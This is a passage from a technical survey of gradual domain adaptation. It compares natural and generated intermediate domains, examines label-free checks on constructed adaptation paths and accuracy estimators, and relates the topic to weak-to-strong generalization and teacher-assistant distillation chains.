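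The margin argument from the first section predicts that the position of the intermediate domain matters. If a classifier can tolerate a turn of 40 degrees, any position between 20 and 40 degrees keeps both steps within that limit, while a domain at 5 degrees leaves a step of 55, which is little better than the full 60. A bound based on total angle would predict no difference, because the total is 60 degrees wherever the domain is placed. FlowGDA aligns features by regression and doesn't rely on pseudo-labels, so the margin argument applies to it only by analogy, but the pattern is what we would expect.

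Finding the midpoint is easy on Rotated MNIST because the angles are known. On other data, a midpoint that looks sensible can be a bad choice, as it was for one of the structures Dardeno and colleagues simulated.

### How many natural domains are enough

*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* tests its method, STDW, with zero to four natural domains on the same 45-degree rotation and the other three benchmarks. STDW shifts the loss weight between neighbouring domains instead of generating points. The table gives its accuracy with four increments.

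| Natural domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.6% ± 1.2 | 86.6% ± 0.1 | 85.1% ± 0.5 | 71.8% ± 0.1 |
| 1 | 96.8% ± 0.1 | 98.3% ± 0.0 | 84.7% ± 0.2 | 74.4% ± 0.1 |
| 2 | 96.8% ± 0.1 | 98.3% ± 0.0 | 83.9% ± 0.1 | 74.2% ± 0.0 |
| 3 | 97.0% ± 0.1 | 98.3% ± 0.0 | 84.9% ± 0.4 | 73.9% ± 0.0 |
| 4 | 96.9% ± 0.0 | 98.2% ± 0.0 | 85.4% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 0.0 |

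On the digit benchmarks, the first natural domain adds 12 to 13 points and the next three add nothing. With plain self-training in the experiments of He and colleagues, the first natural domain adds only 6 points on Rotated MNIST, and accuracy is still rising with four. The value of a natural domain therefore depends heavily on the method. One likely reason is that the classifiers start at different accuracies. A classifier that is already right on more than 80% of the target is probably right on nearly all the digits at half the target angle, so it needs only one intermediate domain, while a classifier that starts at 50% needs several.

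As noted earlier, the results of two Rotated MNIST experiments in this paper differ by 4.5 points, so small differences are not reliable. The 13-point gain from the first natural domain is much larger than that gap.

On Portraits, adding natural domains makes no clear difference. Accuracy is 85.1% with none and 85.4% with four, with a dip in between. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* argues for generating domains partly because real ones are often "unavailable or ineffective", and these results are the best support for "ineffective" among the experiments here. However, He and colleagues found that natural domains raised accuracy on Portraits by 8.7 points, starting from a classifier 12 points weaker. The intermediate decades are informative, but they may not be necessary when the starting classifier is strong enough.

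Moving the loss weight in more increments can replace natural domains when the shift is mild. On Cover Type, four increments with no natural domains gave 71.8% accuracy, about the same as two natural domains with no increments (71.5%). On Rotated MNIST, accuracy without natural domains never exceeded 83.6%, regardless of the number of increments, while one natural domain with no increments gave 95.9%.

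### Two crescents turned by 90 degrees

*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* compares GIFT's mixtures with true intermediate data on a toy problem, using a tiny network with one hidden layer. The source is two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and the target is the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees. Some regions of the plane belong to one class in the source and the other in the target, so no single classifier can do well on both domains.

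On this problem, the source classifier scores about 50% on the target, no better than guessing between two classes. Natural intermediate data raise accuracy by about 40 points, while GIFT's generated mixtures raise it by about 20.

That is better than GOAT's result on digits rotated by 45 degrees, although the rotation is twice as large. The two cases differ in too many ways to say why. For example, averaging two images of digits can double the strokes, whereas the average of two points on a plane is at least a plausible point. GIFT also keeps only the mixtures that its teacher labels most confidently, which can discard some of the bad ones. The published figures are round numbers from a single illustration, without margins of error, so "half" should not be taken as a general estimate of how generated steps compare with natural ones.

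Abnar and colleagues could have repeated the comparison on real photographs. For their CIFAR10 rotation test, they set aside a third of the training images and rotated them by 5 to 55 degrees, the range between source and target. But their main tables report only GIFT and self-training on the target, with no run that uses these intermediate images.

### When plain gradual self-training loses to mixtures

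Natural domains don't guarantee better results than generated ones if the method using them is weak. The STDW paper's experiments on damaged CIFAR images also test plain gradual self-training on increasing levels of damage, which serve as natural domains. The table compares this method's average error rates with those given earlier for STDW and for GTTA's mixtures.

| Method | Intermediate data | Ten classes | A hundred classes |
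|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | none | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| Gradual self-training | natural, milder damage | 28.1% | 33.3% |
| GTTA | mixtures | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| STDW | natural, milder damage | 15.5% | 25.8% |

Gradual self-training has a higher error than the mixtures on 14 of the 15 kinds of image corruption with ten classes, and on 10 of 15 with a hundred. It does worst on noise. With Gaussian noise and ten classes, its error is 50.0%, against 23.4% for GTTA. A simple baseline that only recomputes the network's normalisation statistics (running averages used to rescale each layer's output) on the test images has an average error of 20.4% with ten classes, well below that of gradual self-training.

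This suggests that much of the damage in these tests distorts the scale of the network's internal signals, and that correcting the scale works well with or without intermediate steps. STDW uses the natural levels and does at least as well as GTTA, so these results don't show that mixtures are better than natural images. The methods also differ in much more than their intermediate data, so finding out which kind is better would require running one method with both.

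### Small networks and tuned settings

All these comparisons use small or medium-sized networks. He and colleagues used four convolutional layers with 32 channels each, followed by three fully connected layers. The STDW benchmarks used three convolutional layers, and Huang and colleagues used an encoder of the same depth. The damaged-image tests used larger networks of 28 and 29 layers, but these were trained only on CIFAR images.

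A large pretrained model might improve generated domains if its features straighten out a shift such as rotation, so that averages land where natural data lie. It might also be accurate enough on the target from the start that neither kind of step matters much, and STDW's results on Portraits are weak evidence for this. Abnar's team used a 101-layer network pretrained on ImageNet for their four natural shifts, but had no natural intermediate domains for comparison.

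Target labels also influenced some of the settings. He and colleagues chose the second layer as the feature space because it gave the highest target accuracy on Rotated MNIST with two natural domains, then kept it for every other experiment. That choice favours the generated domains in the Rotated MNIST rows with two natural domains, and may favour them in the other Rotated MNIST rows. They propose choosing the number of generated domains without target labels, by using confidently pseudo-labelled target images as a validation set. But their comparison with CoVi on Rotated MNIST and Portraits uses the best GOAT figure in each row, judged by the real target labels.

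The STDW paper describes its settings as "carefully tuned" but doesn't say on which data. Its headline accuracy on Rotated MNIST, 97.6%, is the best of the 25 combinations of domain count and increments it reports. On Portraits, its headline accuracy is 87.1%, a full percentage point above the best of the 25 combinations. Huang and colleagues list one set of learning rates and loss weights for all their benchmarks, which leaves less room for tuning.

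Such tuning can easily change a result by a few points, enough to reverse the order of the methods on Portraits or Cover Type. It can't plausibly explain the 28-point gap between natural and generated domains on Rotated MNIST, particularly since the choice of feature space favoured the generated ones.

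## How can a constructed path be checked without target labels?

Without target labels, no check can confirm that a constructed path leads each source class to the same class in the target. The available checks catch some failures, such as a path that merges two classes, but a path that swaps two classes can pass most of them. About 40 labelled target examples are enough to expose an error as large as a swap.

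A practitioner has to choose a method, a feature layer and a number of steps, and these choices can change accuracy a great deal. On Color-Shift MNIST with no natural domains, GOAT reached 54.4% with one generated domain and 79.1% with four. On the other three benchmarks He and colleagues tested, the number of generated domains changed accuracy by less than three points. Their claim that GOAT is robust to this number, and so generally needs no tuning, holds on those three but not on Color-Shift MNIST.

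According to *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), most papers on adaptation algorithms choose among saved versions of a model by their accuracy on target labels, even though the problem assumes those labels are unavailable.

### Why no check works in general

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy can be worked out only if the source data and the unlabelled target data determine the label probabilities of every target input, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier. On the circle, a classifier that is perfect for one direction of turn is always wrong for the other, so any estimate of its accuracy is off by at least 50 percentage points for one of the two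 directions.

The problem also arises in less symmetrical cases. Garg and colleagues compare two common assumptions about shifts, and a made-up medical test shows the difference. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, and a classifier uses the test result as its prediction. In the source, half the people are sick, 60% test positive, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the target, only 36% test positive.

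If sickness has become rarer but the test's error rates among sick and healthy people are unchanged, 10% of people are sick and accuracy is 72%. If instead the chance of being sick given each test result is unchanged, with 75% of positives sick and 87.5% of negatives healthy, accuracy is 83%. The unlabelled data fit both explanations, so they can't determine which accuracy is correct.

### Six checks on the rotating classes

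Suppose again that class A starts at 0 degrees and class B at 180, and that the true turn is 120 degrees. One constructed path turns the data forward by 120 degrees and another turns them back by 60, both in steps of 20. Self-training along either path ends with the same boundary, from 30 to 210 degrees, but the two final classifiers assign opposite labels to each side of it.

| Check | Forward path (every target label right) | Backward path (every target label wrong) |
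|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on the target | same | same |
| Agreement with the source classifier's pseudo-labels | 0% | 100% |
| Wasserstein distance from the end of the path to the target | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the target labelled A | 50% | 50% |
| Source predictions recovered after a round trip | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the labelled source | 0% | 100% |

Four checks can't separate the two classifiers, and the other two prefer the wrong one.

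He and colleagues propose validating on target images that have confident pseudo-labels. If each candidate classifier supplies its own pseudo-labels, it always scores 100%. If one fixed classifier supplies them, the score measures agreement with that classifier. Suppose the source classifier supplies the labels and 70% of them are right. A perfect candidate would then score 70%, while an unchanged copy of the source classifier would score 100%. The check is useful only when nearly all the confident predictions are right, and then the shift is probably mild.

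Confidence is hard to trust here. *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings* (2020) points out that nobody can evaluate how reliable a model's uncertainty is on the target without target labels. Class imbalance makes confidence even harder to trust. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe networks that are overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A validation set of confident examples would therefore contain too few examples of the rare classes.

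The Wasserstein distance to the target, which GGF uses to decide when to stop, can reveal a path that stops short of the target or overshoots it, but it does not measure whether the classes are matched correctly. If ten digits formed ten clusters of equal size and shape, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 ways to map the source clusters onto the target clusters. All of them would end at distance zero, but only one would map every digit to its correct cluster.

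**Class balance.** A path that collapses two classes into one leaves the classifier predicting some classes too often. *InfoMax* is a score that penalises this:

$$H\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i} p(y\mid x_i)\Big) - \frac1n\sum_i H\big(p(y\mid x_i)\big)$$

*H* is entropy, so the score is high when each prediction is confident and the predictions as a whole are spread evenly across the classes. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses it to choose training settings, together with a second score that favours the model closest to the consensus of all candidates.

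InfoMax assumes that the target classes are equally common. If there are two classes and 70% of the target is class A, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.61, while an equally confident one that assigns half the target to each class scores 0.69. Comparing predictions with the source class proportions avoids this problem, but it requires the target proportions to be similar. If class A makes up 70% of the source but 30% of the target, a classifier that gets every label wrong matches the source proportions exactly.

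Chen and Chao refine their order using cycle-consistency, which tests whether a classifier that adapts to the target and back still makes its original predictions. On the backward path, class A moves to −20, −40 and −60 degrees, and the boundary follows in steps of 20 degrees. Every constructed point keeps the label of its source point. When the classifier adapts back to the source, the boundary moves back through the same positions and the classifier recovers every source prediction exactly, even though it labelled the whole target wrongly.

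A classifier can pass the check even without a path. If the source classifier self-trains directly on the target, it labels the point at 300 degrees as A and the point at 120 degrees as B, and the new boundary runs from 30 to 210 degrees. This boundary leaves both source points on their original sides, so returning to the source recovers their original labels. With noisy data, the check might favour the wrong path, because the correct one needs more rounds of self-training, each of which can add errors.

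The round trip catches paths that destroy information, such as the crossed pairing in the four-point example, which merged both classes into one point labelled B. A classifier trained on that point would probably label both source points B after the return trip, giving 50% accuracy.

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) include a version of this check in *SKADA-Bench*, comparing the returning labels with the true source labels. They tested 20 adaptation methods without deep networks, and a few with them, on shifts in images, text, tables and biomedical signals. Settings chosen by label-free scores performed clearly worse than settings chosen with target labels. Even the label-free results are somewhat optimistic, because they chose which score to use for each method by its average accuracy on the real targets. They left the round trip out of the deep-learning tests because it means training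 every network twice.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

Other methods try to put a number on target accuracy. **Average thresholded confidence** (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, works in two steps:

1. On labelled source data that the classifier has not trained on, find the confidence threshold for which the share of examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy.
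2. On the target, report the share of examples above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

If a classifier is 95% accurate on the source, ATC sets its confidence threshold just above the least confident 5% of source examples. If 70% of target examples are above that threshold, ATC estimates 70% accuracy on the target. Garg and colleagues found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a wide range of image and text shifts. On the backward path, though, the classifier labels every source example correctly and is more confident on the target than on the source, so ATC estimates 100% accuracy.

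**Deep embedded validation** computes the classifier's loss on labelled source examples and gives more weight to those that look like target data. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, obtain the weights from a classifier that separates source from target in feature space:

$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

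Here *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of source and target examples. With equal numbers, a source example that looks 80% likely to come from the target counts four times. You et al. assume covariate shift and a source that covers every region where target data lie. Both assumptions are doubtful for shifts large enough to need a path. On the circle, the weights can't help because the backward classifier is right on every source point and the forward one is wrong on all of them, so the backward one scores better under any weighting.

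**Agreement between models** can be used to estimate target accuracy without target labels. On many shifts, plotting the target accuracy of many neural networks against their source accuracy gives points close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that when this holds, plotting how often pairs of networks agree on the target against how often they agree on the source gives nearly the same line. If that line links 90% agreement on the source to 60% on the target, a network with 90% source accuracy should reach about 60% on the target.

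The regularity is not universal, as its discoverers acknowledge. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement systematically overestimates accuracy when networks rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the source but not in the target. Models adapted along the same constructed path have a similar problem, because they share any mistake in the path. Comparing models adapted along paths built by different methods would be better. If they disagree, at least one path is wrong, but they may also agree because all the methods moved the data along the shortest route, which can be the wrong one.

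### How the estimates fare under large shifts

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tested such estimates on ten image benchmarks and one text benchmark, along with two methods that give a lower bound on accuracy instead of a best guess. Both methods train a critic, a second classifier that must agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data. The more the critic can disagree, the lower the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) proposed one of the methods, Dis². Mishra and Liu proposed the other, ODD, which stops rewarding disagreement where source and target data overlap.

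The table separates ordinary classifiers from those trained adversarially to make source and target features hard to tell apart. "Safe" means the estimate did not exceed the true accuracy.

| Method | Average error, ordinary | Safe, ordinary | Average error, adversarial | Safe, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 10.9 points | 3% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.3 points | 20% |
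| Dis² | 15.3 points | 99% | 8.8 points | 75% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% | 7.4 points | 73% |

ATC has the smallest error for ordinary classifiers, but it overestimates accuracy in about 71% of cases. According to Mishra and Liu, overestimates are especially common under large shifts. An error of 7 points is too large to choose between path settings that usually differ by less.

The two critic methods are safer, but less so for adversarially trained classifiers, because training the features to overlap removes the signs of shift that the critic needs. A path that successfully moves source features onto the target could have the same effect. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that the guarantee also requires the trained critic to reach at least as large a gap between target and source disagreement as the true labels would. A poorly trained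 critic makes the bound too optimistic.

On the circle, a good critic can agree with either final classifier on the whole source and disagree with it on the whole target, so the bound correctly gives no accuracy guarantee for either classifier. This doesn't help to choose a path, but it is a warning that the data aren't enough to decide between the paths.

Work from 2026 improves the estimates but does not remove this limit. Li and colleagues calibrate confidence separately for each class and combine several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report cutting the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on segmentation. They focus on shifts in how the data were recorded, such as a different scanner, and fit the calibration on source labels, so a swap of two classes would still go unnoticed. *When does distribution shift break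 graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested ATC and agreement mainly under covariate shift. On graph data, a label-free estimate tracked the falling accuracy much more closely than assuming no change, though not exactly.

### Thresholds along the path

Confidence is more useful for filtering pseudo-labels within a path than for judging the path. Heidarizadeh and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) derive an error bound for gradual self-training that separates the effect of filtering on coverage, the share of examples the classifier keeps, from its effect on the error rate of the pseudo-labels for those examples.

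Suppose a domain has 1,000 examples and 100 wrong pseudo-labels. If the 100 least confident examples include 60 of the errors, discarding them lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.4%. Discarding 400 examples that include 90 of the errors lowers it to 1.7%. But the classifier then trains on only 60% of the domain, and the missing examples may well be the ones closest to the next domain.

Heidarizadeh and colleagues give the first theoretical justification for percentile thresholds, which keep a fixed share of the most confident examples at every step. Under conditions they call mild, both the coverage penalty and the pseudo-label error accumulate only logarithmically. They tested the theory on natural domains and on domains generated by optimal transport.

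Practitioners can measure coverage without labels, but not pseudo-label error. The theory controls this error by assuming that confidence is well calibrated or that few examples lie near the boundary. The backward path on the circle keeps every point far from the boundary at each step, yet it ends with 100% error. Calibration fails completely on this path, and the failure can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

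### What forty target labels would buy

A random sample of labelled target examples gives an unbiased estimate of target accuracy, whatever the shift. Suppose a classifier passes if it gets at least 26 of 40 such examples right. A classifier with 50% accuracy would pass 4.0% of the time, and one with 75% accuracy would fail 5.4% of the time. So 40 labels would reveal most failures as large as those on rotated digits.

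Detecting smaller differences takes far more labels. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, telling 75% accuracy from 80% takes about 750 labels, and telling 84% from 85% takes about 14,000. The Portraits target contains only 2,000 photographs, so labelling all of it wouldn't be enough to reliably detect the one-point differences that separate many published methods there.

Choosing between two classifiers takes fewer labels if we label only examples on which they disagree. In a two-class task, exactly one of them is right on each such example. Suppose the better classifier is right and the worse one wrong on 30% of target examples, and the reverse is true on 5%, so their accuracies differ by 25 points. Labeling five random disagreements then identifies the better classifier 98% of the time. On the circle, the forward and backward classifiers disagree everywhere, so a single label is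 enough to choose between them.

You et al. object to using target labels for validation because training on them often improves accuracy more. In active learning, the learner requests labels for the examples expected to be most useful and trains on them. *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training* (2021) applies active learning to a changing environment, whereas earlier active methods assumed a fixed source and target. Sagawa and Hino also cite an active version of gradual domain adaptation, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues published with its own dataset in 2022.

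Active learning methods often request labels where the model is uncertain, but a classifier that has followed the wrong path may be confident on every example. The examples these methods choose are also unrepresentative, so accuracy on them is a biased estimate of accuracy on the whole target. Someone who can label 200 examples could draw the first 40 at random to check the path, then use active learning to choose the other 160.

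## Can supervisors of intermediate strength be made in the same way?

Intermediate supervisors are easy to make, but they help less reliably than natural intermediate domains. A middle-sized model can learn from a weaker model's labels and then label data for a stronger one. Such chains have raised accuracy on chess puzzles, but they helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in a test of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

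The question comes from AI safety. Developers steer language models partly through people's judgements of the answers, and people will judge badly when they can't understand the answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI imitated this situation with two models. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak teacher, on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels alone. The student usually ended up more accurate than its teacher, which they call weak-to-strong generalization.

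### How much of the gap a student closes

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

*P* is accuracy on a test set, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after fine-tuning on true labels. PGR is 0 for a student that only matches its teacher and 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling.

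In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was the teacher for two student networks that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. The task was to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Student | Teacher | Student, teacher's labels | Student, true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

For the second student, the PGR is (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 7.6/18.3. This student is more accurate than the first but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

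PGR also doesn't account for how well the student performed before fine-tuning. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested Alibaba's open Qwen3 language models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The teacher scored 52.6%. The largest student scored 86.0% after training on the teacher's labels and 87.0% after training on true labels, which gives a PGR of 97%. But the same student scored 79.4% with no fine-tuning, which is already a PGR of 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from that starting score, which gives a recovery of 86.8%.

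### What changes along the path

The formula for gradual self-training needs only one change to describe a chain of models:

$$h_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}_t} \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell\big(f(x),\, h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

In a chain of models, each step uses a larger model, so the family of classifiers 𝓗 has an index *t*. The datasets *S*ₜ all come from one distribution, and the labeller changes. In domain adaptation, 𝓗 stays the same and the distribution behind *S*ₜ changes. A third version keeps the model fixed and makes the tasks harder.

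| | Gradual self-training | Chain of models | Chain of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | labelled source data | weak model trained on true labels | model trained on easy tasks with true labels |
| End | target data | strong model | hard tasks |
| Changes at each step | inputs | labeller | difficulty of the inputs |
| Stays the same | model family | input distribution | model |

The chain of tasks is an ordinary problem of shifting inputs. Burns and colleagues describe training on easy examples and testing on hard ones as a classic covariate shift problem, whereas their main experiments are about wrong labels.

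This difference affects whether short steps should help. In domain adaptation, short steps keep the pseudo-labels right, and the next classifier should agree with them. In a chain of models, the data distribution stays the same and the teacher's labels are wrong at a certain rate from the start, so a student that reproduces them perfectly gains nothing. Burns and colleagues likewise argue that, with unlimited training data, fitting the weak labels should give a PGR of zero.

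So the student has to disagree with its teacher where the teacher is wrong. This happened in the experiments, and larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though training pushed both to imitate it. The students still learned some of the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, but finding that peak requires true labels.

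Regularisation seems to matter less here than in gradual self-training, where removing it nearly halved the accuracy on rotated digits. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard regularisers. Their students differ from the teacher because of what they learned in pretraining, and because large models seem to have trouble fitting the particular mistakes of small ones.

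### Teacher assistants

Earlier research used intermediate models in the opposite direction. Knowledge distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, so that the small one can run on a phone or a sensor. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found that a better teacher does not always produce a better student. They paired a student that had two convolutional layers with teachers that had 4, 6, 8 and 10. The larger teachers were more accurate, but as teacher size increased, the student's accuracy rose and then fell.

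"Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant" suggests two reasons why a student's accuracy falls when its teacher is too large. The student can't match the outputs of a much more complex network, and a larger teacher is more certain, so its output probabilities contain less information about which classes resemble each other. The paper's remedy is a teacher assistant, a network of intermediate size that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student.

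| Network and dataset | Through an assistant | Teacher only | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 73.51% | 72.57% | 70.16% |
| Plain network, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 44.57% | 41.09% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 88.98% | 88.65% | 88.52% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.82% | 61.41% | 61.37% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 67.36% | 66.60% | 65.20% |

The assistant adds between 0.3 and 0.9 points of test accuracy. The accuracies are those an automatic tuning program reached after 120 trials, and there are no margins of error, so the smaller gains may not be real. But accuracy is higher with the assistant in every row, which is some evidence that it helps.

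Their more useful finding is that the best assistant was near the midpoint between student and teacher in accuracy, rather than in size. With a student of 2 layers and a teacher of 10, the midpoint in size is 6 layers, but an assistant with 4 layers gave the best student on both CIFAR datasets. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks of every size without a teacher, the 4-layer network's accuracy was closest to the average for the 2-layer and 10-layer networks. The same rule held for the ResNets. With a student of size 8 and a teacher of size 110, the best assistants had sizes 14 and 20, far below the midpoint of 59.

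A badly placed assistant does not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that an assistant of any size beats direct distillation, but this does not hold in their own results for the plain network on CIFAR-100. The 6-layer assistant only equalled direct distillation, at 44.57%, and the 8-layer one did slightly worse, at 44.28%. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one natural domain on rotated digits, where positions near either end did worst.

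On CIFAR-100, Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried every path from 10 layers down to 2 that used only even sizes. Using every even size along the way worked best for both the 2-layer and 4-layer students, although all the multi-step paths gave similar results for the 2-layer student.

None of this carries over directly to weak teachers. In distillation, the teacher is better than the student will ever be, and each step should lose as little performance as possible. These students train on the true labels as well as the teacher's outputs. In a weak-to-strong chain, there are no true labels after the start, and the final model has to be much better than the model that supplied the first labels.

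### Chains of model sizes

Burns and colleagues tested such a chain, which they call bootstrapping, with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spans seven orders of magnitude. The idea is old in AI safety. People would supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to supervise a somewhat stronger one, and so on. The results differed across the study's three settings.

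In the chess puzzle task, the model reads the moves of a game and must produce the best next move. When a small model taught a much larger one directly, the PGR was close to zero, but between models of similar size it could exceed 40%. Burns and colleagues then ran chains with two intermediate sizes, using 50,000 new puzzles for each of the three steps. The chains raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size under the chain, whereas it levelled off under direct teaching.

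The language tasks were 22 two-class problems on subjects such as common sense, ethics and sentiment. In preliminary experiments, the chain improved results on them only slightly.

In reward modelling, the model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Direct teaching usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the chain recovered no more.

Burns and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the PGR changes with step size. In chess it falls as the gap widens, so several short steps should work better than one long one. In the other two settings it rises or stays about the same. A made-up example shows how much of the pattern this explains. Suppose four models reach 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy when trained on true labels, and the weakest teaches the strongest either directly or through the two in between.

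| PGR of the long step | PGR of each short step | Final accuracy, direct | Final accuracy, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 43.0% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 30% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 43.0% | 45.6% |

In the first row, which resembles chess, the chain goes from 40% to 44.0%, then 50.4%, then 58.2%. The second row resembles the language tasks, and the chain makes no real difference.

The third row resembles reward modelling, where the calculated gain is 2.6 points but Burns and colleagues saw no such gain. Noise could easily hide a gain that small. It is also possible that later steps in a chain recover less than the first. Burns and colleagues measured PGR for a short step using teachers trained on true labels, but an intermediate model in a chain learns from a weaker model's labels, and its remaining mistakes may be exactly those that the next model can't correct either. If so, single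 steps are not a sound basis for predicting a chain's result.

Pretraining also complicates the chess results. The GPT-4 pretraining data included games by strong players, so the large models could solve many puzzles without fine-tuning. Students with much weaker teachers sometimes did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. Part of the chain's benefit in those cases may have come from limiting the damage from weak labels.

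### A chain with a filter

Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a similar chain in 2026 on chess puzzles, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They added a small network that uses the teacher's internal representation at the last word of its answer to estimate whether its label is correct. They trained this network on puzzles with known solutions, then kept only the weak labels that it scored highest.

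| Supervision | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, direct from 0.6B | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| All labels, chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered labels, direct from 0.6B | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered labels, direct from 8B | | | 46.1% |
| Filtered labels, chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| True labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

For the 14B student, the chain added 1 point without the filter and 4.1 points with it, while the filter alone added 6 points. The 0.6B teacher solves only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that the filter keeps are right.

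The chain did better than an equal number of true labels, 48.2% against 40.0%, mostly because of which puzzles the student saw. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for the direct step from 0.6B but replaced the teacher's moves with the true solutions, the 14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% with the teacher's moves. The filter tends to choose easier puzzles, but that can't be the whole explanation, since random puzzles of matching difficulty helped the small students and not the large ones.

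Training the filter also requires true labels. Each new teacher has its own internal representations and so needs its own filter, and in this experiment the filters were trained on solved puzzles from the same collection. The chain is therefore closer to gradual self-training with some checked examples at every step than to a strong model learning from weak labels alone, so it's no surprise that it works better. On other tasks, the filter can be trained on a different labelled dataset in the same format, such as another set of multiple-choice questions. It worked poorly when the format changed, as from multiple choice to chess.

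Burns and colleagues gained less from simpler filters. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the weak teacher was most confident, which helped when the labels were very poor (around 60% accuracy) but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Mixing labels instead of adding models

The mixing methods for domains compute a weighted average of source and target. Two models of different sizes have no matching parameters to average, but their labels can be mixed, and this is what the most successful method of Burns and colleagues does on language tasks. They train the student to match

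$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x)$$

where *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(*x*) is the teacher's label as a probability and *f̂*(*x*) is the student's own current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. At the start the labels come from the teacher alone. Later, the student's own view counts for half or more, so the supervisor's strength increases without any intermediate model.

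With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. The second term is ordinary self-training with hard labels, so a student that is confidently wrong reinforces its own errors. Burns and colleagues also set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as positive, which is safe on their tasks because the classes are balanced. On other tasks, the class proportions would have to be estimated, and the procedure is practical only with few classes.

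An intermediate supervisor made from the teacher and student together was far more useful than one made from a model of intermediate size. Chains gave small improvements on the same tasks.

### Several weak teachers at once

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, varied the teacher's strength by training AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time, and confirmed on ImageNet that the PGR falls steadily as the teacher gets weaker. They gave the student several specialised teachers rather than inserting models between teacher and student. With two, four or eight teachers, each covered 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes respectively.

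The student first trains on labels from a generalist teacher. Its predictions then determine which specialist labels each picture, and it trains again on those labels, leaving out pictures where teacher and student differ too much. With eight specialists, the method beat a single teacher by more than 15% in PGR. On DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles such as sketches and photographs, the improvement was 17% with hard labels and 14% with soft ones.

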